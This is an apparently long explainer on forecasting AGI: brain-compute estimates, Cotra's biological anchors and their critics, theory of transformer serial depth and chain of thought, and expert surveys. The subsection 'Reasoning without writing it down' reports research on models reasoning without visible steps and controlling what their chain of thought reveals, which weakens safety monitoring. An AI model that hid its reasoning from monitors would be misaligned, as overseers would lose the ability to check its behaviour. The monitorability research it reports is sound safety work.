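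Kurzweil's 2005 book halved his earlier estimate of the brain's computing power. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), uses 10^16 calculations a second for a system that does what each brain region does, and 10^19 for a simulation of every neuron's details. He still expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second in 2023, but it bought about a hundredth of that. He has since lowered his estimate for the brain to 10^14, and by that estimate $1,000 did buy enough computing power to match the brain in 2023.

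Kurzweil's forecast depended on software as well as hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument about software, which is that brain scans double in resolution every year, databases of scans grow just as fast, and working models of brain regions soon follow. He concluded that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing in text as convincingly as a person. As AI Impacts pointed out, he never turned this progress in neuroscience into a timeline, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

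Kurzweil's other date, 2045, marks the "Singularity", when he expects people to merge with far more powerful AI. He calculated that by then, each year's new computers would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains together. AI Impacts could not see why a billion was the right threshold. Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. Language models now converse like people, but their designers did not build them by copying scanned brains, so if he is right about 2029, it will be partly for a reason he did not give.

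### Carlsmith's four methods

By 2020, published estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He compared his question, how much computing power is *enough* to match the brain, to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to span the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

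Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the results of four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the signals between cells. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, the brain sends 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, plus 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second to compute whether each neuron fires. The total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second.

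The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. For example, an efficient image classifier used about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP per second. Suppose a classifier as good as a person needs 100 times as much, and that recognising images uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Then the whole brain is equivalent to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. Carlsmith described his inputs here as "very made-up".

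The limit method is based on the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. The communication method starts from how much information the brain moves around. One version multiplies AI Impacts' estimate of the brain's TEPS by 500 to 600, the ratio of FLOP per second to TEPS in supercomputers.

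| Method | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, from neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, from TEPS | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Even excluding the physical limit, the estimates differ by a factor of 100 million. That is more than 26 doublings, which would take 53 years at one doubling every two years. The two retina estimates concern the same tissue but do not overlap, because Moravec counted only edge and motion detection, whereas the networks are meant to reproduce everything the retina's cells send to the brain.

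Carlsmith gave the mechanistic method the most weight. He thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough for the task, and less than 10% likely that it requires more than 10^21, roughly Dettmers's lower bound. A single H100 reaches 10^15 at its peak, although its memory is far too small for the brain's synapses. Carlsmith left memory and communication out of his estimates and warned that they matter just as much.

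He also warned that having enough hardware does not mean AGI is near, because a neural network needs far more computation to learn a task than to perform it. One image classifier he mentions took about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image but 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

### Biological anchors: the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built her 2020 forecast on this difference. She estimated when someone could afford to *train* a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found her model more informative than any other forecast of this kind.

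Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that an AI with similar abilities would need about ten times as much to run. She estimated the computation needed for training using six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The figures below are rounded and assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What training has to match | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
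| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10^24, before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours or days | 10^35 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network with feedback after weeks or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
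| Evolution | Every nervous system in the history of life | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds. Almost all the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, because there have been so many of them. The last 10% of the probability was for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough.

The three horizon anchors differ in how long the system has to act before it gets feedback. A network that predicts the next word gets it immediately, but one that learns to run a company might have to act for months first, so each training example would take months of computation.

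Cotra then projected how much training computation people could afford. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would make each FLOP about 30% more valuable every year by reducing the computation needed for a given result. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the weighted average, across the anchors, of the probability that people can afford the required computation by then.

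The model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander. Cotra put the chance by 2036 at about 15%.

### The medium-horizon anchor in numbers

The anchor with the most weight shows how the model reaches the middle of the century. The network performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. Studies of how networks learn suggested that one this large would need roughly 10^15 examples. If each example lasts about three hours, or 10^4 seconds, training takes

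10^16 × 10^15 × 10^4 = 10^35 FLOP.

Under Cotra's assumptions, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. After five years of better algorithms, this is equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is still too little by a factor of 67 million.

Spending grows by 41% a year, FLOP per dollar by 32% and the efficiency of algorithms by 30%. Together, these increase effective computation by a factor of 2.4 a year. After fifteen years the shortfall has fallen to a factor of about 110, but by then a single run costs nearly $200 billion. If spending then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, effective computation grows by a factor of 1.8 a year and reaches the target in about 2048.

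The late date comes from the 10^19 seconds (about 300 billion years) of experience that the network needs, and the brain's parallelism is not part of the calculation. Developers can fit that much experience into a few months only because many copies of a network can learn from different examples at the same time.

In August 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to 2040. One of her main reasons was that AI might transform the world by automating AI research alone, which would be easier to achieve. Most of the change came from further thought and discussion rather than new events.

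### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we cannot predict when AGI will arrive by matching their total computation. He compared the method to forecasting from electricity use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

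He also expected researchers to find new methods. The computation needed to train a brain-sized network with the algorithms of 2020 would then be irrelevant, just as the computation that evolution used was irrelevant to people who trained networks with less. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then, so his objection was not an argument for long timelines.

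Carl Shulman, who has worked on AI forecasting for many years, replied in a comment under the essay that the computation available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, but the number of researchers by only a few. He added that most attempts to separate the causes of progress attributed the larger share to hardware. This answers the comparison with electricity, because more computation reliably made AI systems better and more watts did not.

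Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI safety theory, doubted that this was the whole explanation. She asked whether an old chess-style search program could ever match AlphaGo, or an early chatbot match GPT-3, with any plausible amount of extra computation. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, answered with figures from chess. Modern software could win the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would make the same computing more than 1,000 times cheaper. But software matters far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs barely improve with extra computation.

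Both sides can find support in this. New algorithms often help only once there is hardware to run them, so a trend in computing power can track progress even as methods change. But the chess figures also show that how much a better algorithm helps depends on the target, and Cotra's model requires an estimate of this for a target nobody has reached.

Another reply was that the anchors only set bounds on the date. If training by the expensive route becomes affordable in 2052, AGI should probably arrive by then, and a cheaper route would only make it arrive sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection undermines the model as an argument that AGI *must* be decades away, but not as an argument that AGI will probably take less than a century.

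The commenters also disagreed about Moravec's record. Yudkowsky said Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2010, which Christiano thought was a misreading. In his 1988 book, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo found that in the same book Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years. In 2004 Virginia Tech passed 10^13 operations a second for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. The hardware arrived early but AGI did not follow, so either 10^13 was too low or the software term S was at least two decades.

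### What went wrong with 2052

Alexander revisited Cotra's model in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He judged that she had forecast spending and hardware prices fairly well but had been badly wrong about algorithms. She assumed their efficiency would improve by 30% a year. According to data from Epoch AI, it improved by about 200% a year, so the same result took a third as much computation as the year before.

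Alexander drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Davidson's version added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Alexander, both models predicted that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is a difference of about 230-fold. The error about algorithms accounts for a factor of 65, and the rest comes from smaller errors in the same direction, such as not accounting for companies letting training runs go on for longer. Crox found that Davidson's model gives 2030 when the figures are corrected.

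In the medium-horizon example, the date moves from 2048 to about 2033 if algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 and nothing else changes.

Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark that many people were trying to beat. Later research suggested the opposite, since AlexNet's performance had become easy to match and the largest gains were at the frontier. With the study's 68%, the medium-horizon date would have been about 2040, eight years earlier.

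She wrote that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this in an early critique, as an aside to a longer complaint about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now think most likely.

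Some readers of the retrospective suspected that Cotra had chosen the answer first and would have changed other parameters if the model had produced a date that sounded too early. Alexander doubted this, because hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote. Nobody can rule it out, and a model with this many adjustable parameters could have supported almost any date from the 2030s onwards.

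Alexander's retrospective is less convincing about the anchors themselves. He thinks they fit well with how far AI has come and how far it still has to go. But Epoch AI measured how fast computation has grown, which can't show how much AGI requires. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Growing 10.7-fold a year for six years brings that to about 10^29, a millionth of the medium-horizon anchor. Yet by early 2026, METR had found that models could complete tasks that take people several hours. Those tasks are mostly in software, and completing them doesn't amount to matching a person across every kind of work. Still, the finding suggests that the anchor was much too high, perhaps because a system can learn to do long tasks without waiting hours for each piece of feedback.

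For this reason, agreement between the corrected model and current forecasts of about 2030 is weak evidence for either. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* defends Yudkowsky's objection to the method and argues that estimating how much computation AGI needs was always the hard part. Alexander's best reply is that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and that progress has come from building larger data centres and using them better, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky was right that AGI would probably come sooner than 2052, but so far mostly for a reason consistent with Cotra's model.

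### Short timelines from the same brain

Cannell, whose analysis of GPU memory appeared earlier, agreed with some of Yudkowsky's criticisms. He thought Cotra had spread her probability over too many anchors, most of them with little basis in engineering. But he still compared computers with brains. He believed hardware was already close to matching the brain, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty was about algorithms.

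In October 2022 Cannell published a simpler model. He added up the computation used to train a network, and for an animal he counted all the computation its brain had done since birth as training. He argued that this total predicts the abilities of both animals and artificial networks reasonably well. Since the largest training runs were approaching the human total, he gave AGI about a 75% chance by 2032.

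This is close to Cotra's lifetime anchor, which she weighted at only 5%. Cotra thought artificial networks would need vastly more experience to learn than a child does, while Cannell thought their record already showed that they did not. The evidence since then is mixed. Developers have trained several models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none was AGI when it came out, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough by itself. But these models became useful for a wide range of work with a tiny fraction of the computation that Cotra's heavier anchors require.

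Byrnes, who criticized Dettmers's estimate, gives one of the lowest estimates of the hardware AGI needs. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of that time could run an AGI at human speed, once somebody had found the right algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient. Such a PC does roughly 10^14 operations a second but has only 24 gigabytes of fast memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take about 4,000 times as much. His estimate therefore holds only if most of what synapses store is unnecessary for intelligence, which is possible but which nobody has shown.

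Even so, the estimate does not give a date for AGI. If people already have the necessary hardware at home, only the software is missing. Byrnes expects AGI to come from an approach closer to how the brain learns, not from larger language models, so someone who shares his view of hardware could still expect a long wait.

| Forecaster | Brain's operations per second | What has to reach the target | Date |
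|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s for the hardware |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | A $1,000 computer | 2023 for the hardware, 2029 for the Turing test |
| Dettmers, 2015 | at least 10^21 | The fastest supercomputer | Probably after 2080 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10^15 | The total computation of a training run | Median of 2052 |
| Cannell, 2022 | about 10^14 | The total computation of a training run | About 75% by 2032 |
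| Byrnes, 2023 | about 10^14 is enough | A gaming PC | None, since the hardware exists |

Only Dettmers gets a late date from the brain's speed itself. Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power is a tenth of Kurzweil's, yet her median is more than twenty years later than his date for the Turing test, because she added the computation needed for training. Cannell also counted training but arrived at a date twenty years earlier than hers. Forecasters whose estimates for the brain are within a factor of ten of each other can therefore disagree by decades about AGI, mostly because they disagree about how efficiently a machine can learn.

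## The transformer: a parallel design that needed serial steps

Cannell thought transformers had succeeded because they suit the way GPUs read memory. Their designers had much the same aim, and gave up reading a text step by step so that more processors could work on it at once. But this change also left models short of serial depth, and developers later had to put the serial steps back, which suggests that parallelism wasn't AI's main shortage.

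### Reading a thousand words at once

Before 2017, most language systems were recurrent networks. Such a network reads one word at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. The summary after word 500 depends on the summary after word 499, so the network cannot work on both words at once. This leaves a GPU underused. Engineers can give the GPU many texts at once, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that memory limits how many long texts fit.

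The transformer keeps no running summary of the text. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of the other positions, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A word such as "it" can therefore draw directly on the noun it refers to, however far back that noun is. Calculating one position's result doesn't require another position's result from the same layer, so a GPU can calculate them all together as a few large matrix multiplications.

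This works in training because the text already exists. To predict word 501, the network needs words 1 to 500, which are in the training data. A mask hides the later words from each position, and the network makes all its predictions in a single pass. The table compares two six-layer networks on a text of 1,000 words, counting each layer as one step.

| Sequential steps needed | Recurrent network | Transformer |
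|---|---|---|
| To process 1,000 known words in training | 1,005 | 6 |
| To carry information from the first word to the last within one layer | 999 | 1 |
| To write 1,000 new words | 6,000 | 6,000 |

In training, the recurrent network's second layer can start on the first word while its first layer reads the second word, so it needs 1,005 steps rather than 6,000. The last row shows that the advantage disappears when the networks generate text, because each new word must pass through all six layers before the next one can start.

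The smaller of the original transformer models uses 512 numbers per position. At that size, comparing every word with every other in a text of this length takes about twice as many operations as a recurrent layer needs, but nearly all of them can happen at once. Vaswani and colleagues trained this model in 12 hours on eight GPUs. It scored 27.3 on a test of English-to-German translation, where a group of recurrent networks working together had scored 26.3 after about 55 times as much computation.

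### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

A six-layer transformer takes six steps to read a text, whether the text has ten words or ten thousand. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied how this limits what transformers can compute. They compared transformers with circuits of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. For longer inputs the circuit may have more gates, up to some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, but the longest path through the circuit must stay the same length. Such circuits can solve a class of problems called TC0, which includes multiplying long numbers and sorting a list.

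The proof assumes that the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Under that assumption, a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute every operation in a layer, including the sum over all positions. Stacking a fixed number of layers still gives a circuit of fixed depth, so the transformer cannot solve a problem outside TC0 in one pass, however many weights it has. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff. They added that the limits might even help if they steer networks towards solutions that are easier to learn.

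Suppose a text describes five cups in a row and a long list of swaps, such as exchanging the second cup and the fourth, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up. A person would update the row after each swap. A machine with many processors can be quicker, because two successive swaps can be combined into a single rearrangement. It can combine 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, then those into 250, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows by one each time the list doubles.

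David Barrington proved in 1986 that this task is as hard as any in NC1, a class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the cups through lists of every length in one pass. With four cups, a fixed depth is enough.

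The limit is less restrictive in practice than in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their results apply only to sufficiently long inputs and to exact answers. If each layer did one round of combining, a model with 100 layers could handle 2^100 swaps, far more than any text contains.

Learning to use the available depth is harder. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tests transformers with two and six layers on the five-object task. None solved more than 14.4% of the 40-rearrangement sequences exactly, even though their training included sequences of that length and combining the rearrangements in pairs would take only six rounds.

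### Do the assumptions survive the results of autumn 2026?

A proof shows that these transformers stay within TC0, but nobody has proved that the five-cup task lies outside it. In autumn 2026, AI models settled several old questions about how hard certain computations are, and one answer contradicted what many theorists had expected. It is therefore worth checking which assumptions the argument needs.

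The surprising refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponentially long to solve, concerns total running time. An unexpectedly fast algorithm can still consist of steps that must happen in order, so the refutation does not show whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

In November, models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. This means that for circuits that only add and multiply, a quantity called the permanent is much harder to calculate than the determinant, although their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains why this doesn't settle the matching question about circuits that work on bits. Those circuits may be much more powerful, and the proof gives no technique for handling them.

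P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is still open too. Fortnow saw no good approach to it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson, another theorist, wrote that he had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs. The cups example depends on whether TC0 and NC1 differ, not on P versus NP, and *The Lagrangian Brain* (November 2026) still states its result on the condition that they differ.

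The assumption hasn't been refuted, but it is still unproven, and we learned in October that a widely used assumption can be false. Part of the limit has been proved without any such assumption. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer that rounds every result to a fixed number of bits, as real chips do, can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. Theorists have known since the 1980s that these circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, and the five-cup task is at least as hard as that.

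Even with more precise numbers, the true limit may be lower than TC0. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists the conjecture that transformers of fixed width cannot solve every problem in that class.

### Writing as a way to add depth

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't cover a model that reads what it has already written. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for its next pass, so the chain of computation grows with the text. Models use this when they write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. In the cups example, a model can write down the new row after every swap. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 100.

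Li and colleagues proved that if a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing a number of tokens proportional to T. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention fetches the values of the two earlier gates that feed that token's gate, the rest of the layer computes AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the result. The result becomes part of the input, so the next step can use all the layers again. If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way.

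A very short chain adds almost nothing. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 have 1,024 possible combinations, and a wide network can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. A thousand such tokens have 2^1000 combinations, too many for any network to try. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concludes that a chain adds little if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

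The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, possibly different ones for each input length. To see whether training finds them, Li and colleagues generated fresh examples of four tasks and trained small transformers from scratch, separately for each length. They compared three kinds of training:

- The network gives only the final answer.
- The network also learns the intermediate results as extra labels but cannot read them back.
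- The network writes the intermediate results and reads them as it goes.

The extra labels are a useful control because a chain of thought also provides more information about how to do a task. If that information were the whole benefit, the labels alone should help as much, but on the five-object task they did not. Networks that could not read back their intermediate results mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five, while networks with a chain of thought solved the task well. With a chain of thought, even one layer was enough to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. On adding numbers modulo 7, which parallel circuits can do easily, shallow networks could handle sequences of moderate length with the labels alone.

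The experiment made chain of thought easier in one respect, because the researchers wrote the correct steps and tested whether the network could predict each one. A model facing a new problem has to find the steps itself. Li and colleagues also think their theory explains why models that write a row of dots before answering do no better than models that answer immediately, since the dots carry no intermediate results.

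### Problems that more processors cannot speed up

The cups are a mild case because a machine can combine swaps in pairs. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, the 2025 paper with the Sudoku example, covers problems that seem to have no such shortcut. It claims that progress on many important machine learning tasks needs longer sequences of steps, not just more parallel computation.

The paper defines a problem as parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it in a number of rounds that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input's length. All other problems are inherently serial. By this definition the five-cup task is parallel, although Li and colleagues call it "inherently serial". The definition also relies on the unproved belief that some problems with efficient algorithms are serial in this sense.

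One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can perform any computation, so a general shortcut to its thousandth row would be a shortcut for every computation. Colliding particles are similar, because someone could in principle build a computer from billiard balls that bounce off walls and one another. The paper applies this to video. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, a model that has lost track of it must work through the hidden collisions one by one to predict where it comes out.

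The paper's other examples are closer to what people mean by intelligence. In a long series of decisions, the value of an early move may depend on everything that follows. In a mathematics problem, each calculation may depend on the result of an earlier one. The practical evidence fairly consistently favors more serial steps. On four sets of competition problems, models did better with one long chain of thought than with a majority vote over several shorter ones, using the same total number of tokens. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the wide network has over a hundred times as many weights between its layers.

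But these results do not prove that the problems are inherently serial. A longer chain lets a model check its work and change its approach, and a majority vote is a crude way to combine several attempts. School word problems usually take fewer than ten steps, which a model with dozens of layers might do in one pass. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that its claims concern the hardest instances, that a parallel method may handle most of the cases people encounter, and that an approximate answer is often good enough. For problems even harder than these, the amount of computation matters more than its order.

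Running many steps in sequence does not always add depth either. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from random noise and clean it up over many rounds. The paper proves that under certain assumptions, a diffusion model built on a network within TC0 stays within TC0 however many rounds it runs. In one study of text, 32 rounds gave about the same prediction quality as 1,024.

If the hypothesis is right, buying more GPUs will not speed up some kinds of thinking, and chips with faster memory will matter more. This could make AGI more expensive or delay it. But it gives no reason to prefer the brain's design, whose steps are far slower than a chip's.

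### Ten bits a second

The brain also works in parallel but produces some results one at a time. It can recognise a face in about a hundred steps, with billions of cells working together, but a person doing long division writes one digit after another. People also find it hard to do two demanding tasks at once. If they have to respond to two signals in quick succession, they are usually slower to respond to the second.

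Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech quantified this slowness in a survey called *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), they found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at roughly 10 bits per second. The figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. A fast typist who enters 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The brain sends about 10^14 signals each second, or about ten trillion for each bit.

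One objection is that the result depends on what counts as an outcome. The estimate leaves out pressing a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes, because neither changes the text. But the brain has to control those movements, and it also keeps the typist upright and breathing. If all of this counted, the rate would be much higher.

The rate of output is also a poor measure of the thinking behind it. A chess player who spends a minute choosing between 32 equally likely moves produces five bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per second, but may have considered dozens of positions. Slow output does not prove that thought is serial either, because several lines of thought could be running at once. The figure of 10 bits per second is good evidence that people act through a narrow channel, but weaker evidence about what happens before they act.

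A language model generating text has a similar structure, since it does a great deal of parallel arithmetic for each token and then passes on only that token. OpenAI's reported loss of 0.76 on its own code equals about 1.1 bits per token, if the company used natural logarithms. At 50 tokens a second, a model with that loss would produce roughly 55 bits per second, a few times the human figure. If it had 100 layers, it would also run 5,000 layer computations in sequence each second, while a neuron has time for about 200 steps. A layer differs from a neuron's step, but the comparison provides no evidence that current models have less serial depth than people do.

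### Reasoning without writing it down

Models can also do more of their reasoning within a single pass. This affects safety because developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, which helps less if the model can reason without one. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studies how well models can reason without written steps and how well they can control what their written steps reveal, two abilities that make such monitoring harder.

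Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base model, the version after pretraining, has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over the steps they do write. They called both abilities imperfect measures, but expected models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. A correlation across models cannot fully separate the effect of better prediction from the effects of other differences between the models.

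This is consistent with the theorems about fixed depth. Better pretraining does not add layers, but it can teach a network to use them well, for example by remembering results it would otherwise have to work out, or by combining steps in pairs. The transformers that failed on 40 rearrangements could have improved in this way, so their apparent lack of depth was partly a failure to learn.

A looped transformer adds depth more directly by sending its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. With 24 layers and eight loops, each token gets 192 layers of computation in sequence. Training can still process every position of a text in parallel, which keeps GPUs busy. Each loop also passes on thousands of numbers, rather than the single token passed on by a written step. If the number of loops is fixed, a single pass remains within TC0, but the practical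 limit is higher.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares Ouro models, a family of looped transformers, at four to eight loops. On most tasks they wrote about as much text with eight loops as with four, so the added depth did not simply replace written reasoning. draganover mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, is a looped transformer. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes safety researchers' concern that this model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

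### Which of the two is in short supply

Current AI has plenty of parallelism. The transformer can use more parallel hardware in training than any recurrent network could, and its theoretical limits come from how parallel it is. Someone who made the parallelism argument in 2014 would have predicted that AI would be limited by too little parallelism.

Models that had to answer at once had too little serial depth. Chain of thought largely fixed this without a new kind of chip, by letting a model run as many times as a problem needs. The remaining limits are speed and cost. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes five and a half hours, and adding GPUs does little to shorten it. That is inconvenient but well within the time people spend on hard problems.

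Getting a long chain right is the harder part. If each of 1,000 steps is correct 99.9% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, the whole chain is correct only 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it is correct 90% of the time. In tests reported in *The Lagrangian Brain*, a looped transformer that ran once for every symbol had enough depth for the five-object task but still was not exact. A recurrent network, which is serial by design, also became less accurate as the sequences grew longer. More steps help only if the network has learned to do each one reliably or to correct its errors.

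Models have improved quickly at this where they can check their work. The November proofs that VP ≠ VNP are long arguments in which each part depends on earlier ones, and both companies published versions that a computer had checked line by line. Business plans and laboratory work have no such checker, so models may take longer to become as reliable there. How much longer depends on how models learn and get feedback, and can't be calculated from the number of parallel processors or serial steps.

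## What surveys, forecasters and company leaders predict, and how they have done

Most current forecasts of AGI are based on surveys of AI researchers, pooled estimates from people with good forecasting records, or trends in what AI systems can do, rather than on the brain. Since 2023, these methods have produced median dates ranging from 2027 to 2116, partly because the forecasters were predicting different events. We can now compare many of their short-range forecasts with what happened.

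### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known series of surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They got 352 replies, and 738 in a second round in 2022. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, they invited researchers who had published in six venues, and 2,778 took part. They kept nearly all the questions the same, so the rounds can be compared.

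Some respondents estimated when machines without human help would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the organisers call high-level machine intelligence. The others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which the organisers call full automation of labour. The table gives the year in which the respondents' combined probability reaches 50%.

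| Round | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next year, when ChatGPT came out.

Taken literally, the last column makes no sense. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later. In 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, attribute the gap to deployment, which they say full automation requires in addition to capability. But AI Impacts told both groups to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. (Language models did the primary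 drafting of the review, and researchers checked and revised it.)

The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to estimate when particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be, and name an occupation that would be among the last. People who have just thought of a job that is hard to automate probably give later dates. The question about tasks did not follow similar questions, and different people answered it, so no one had to reconcile the two answers.

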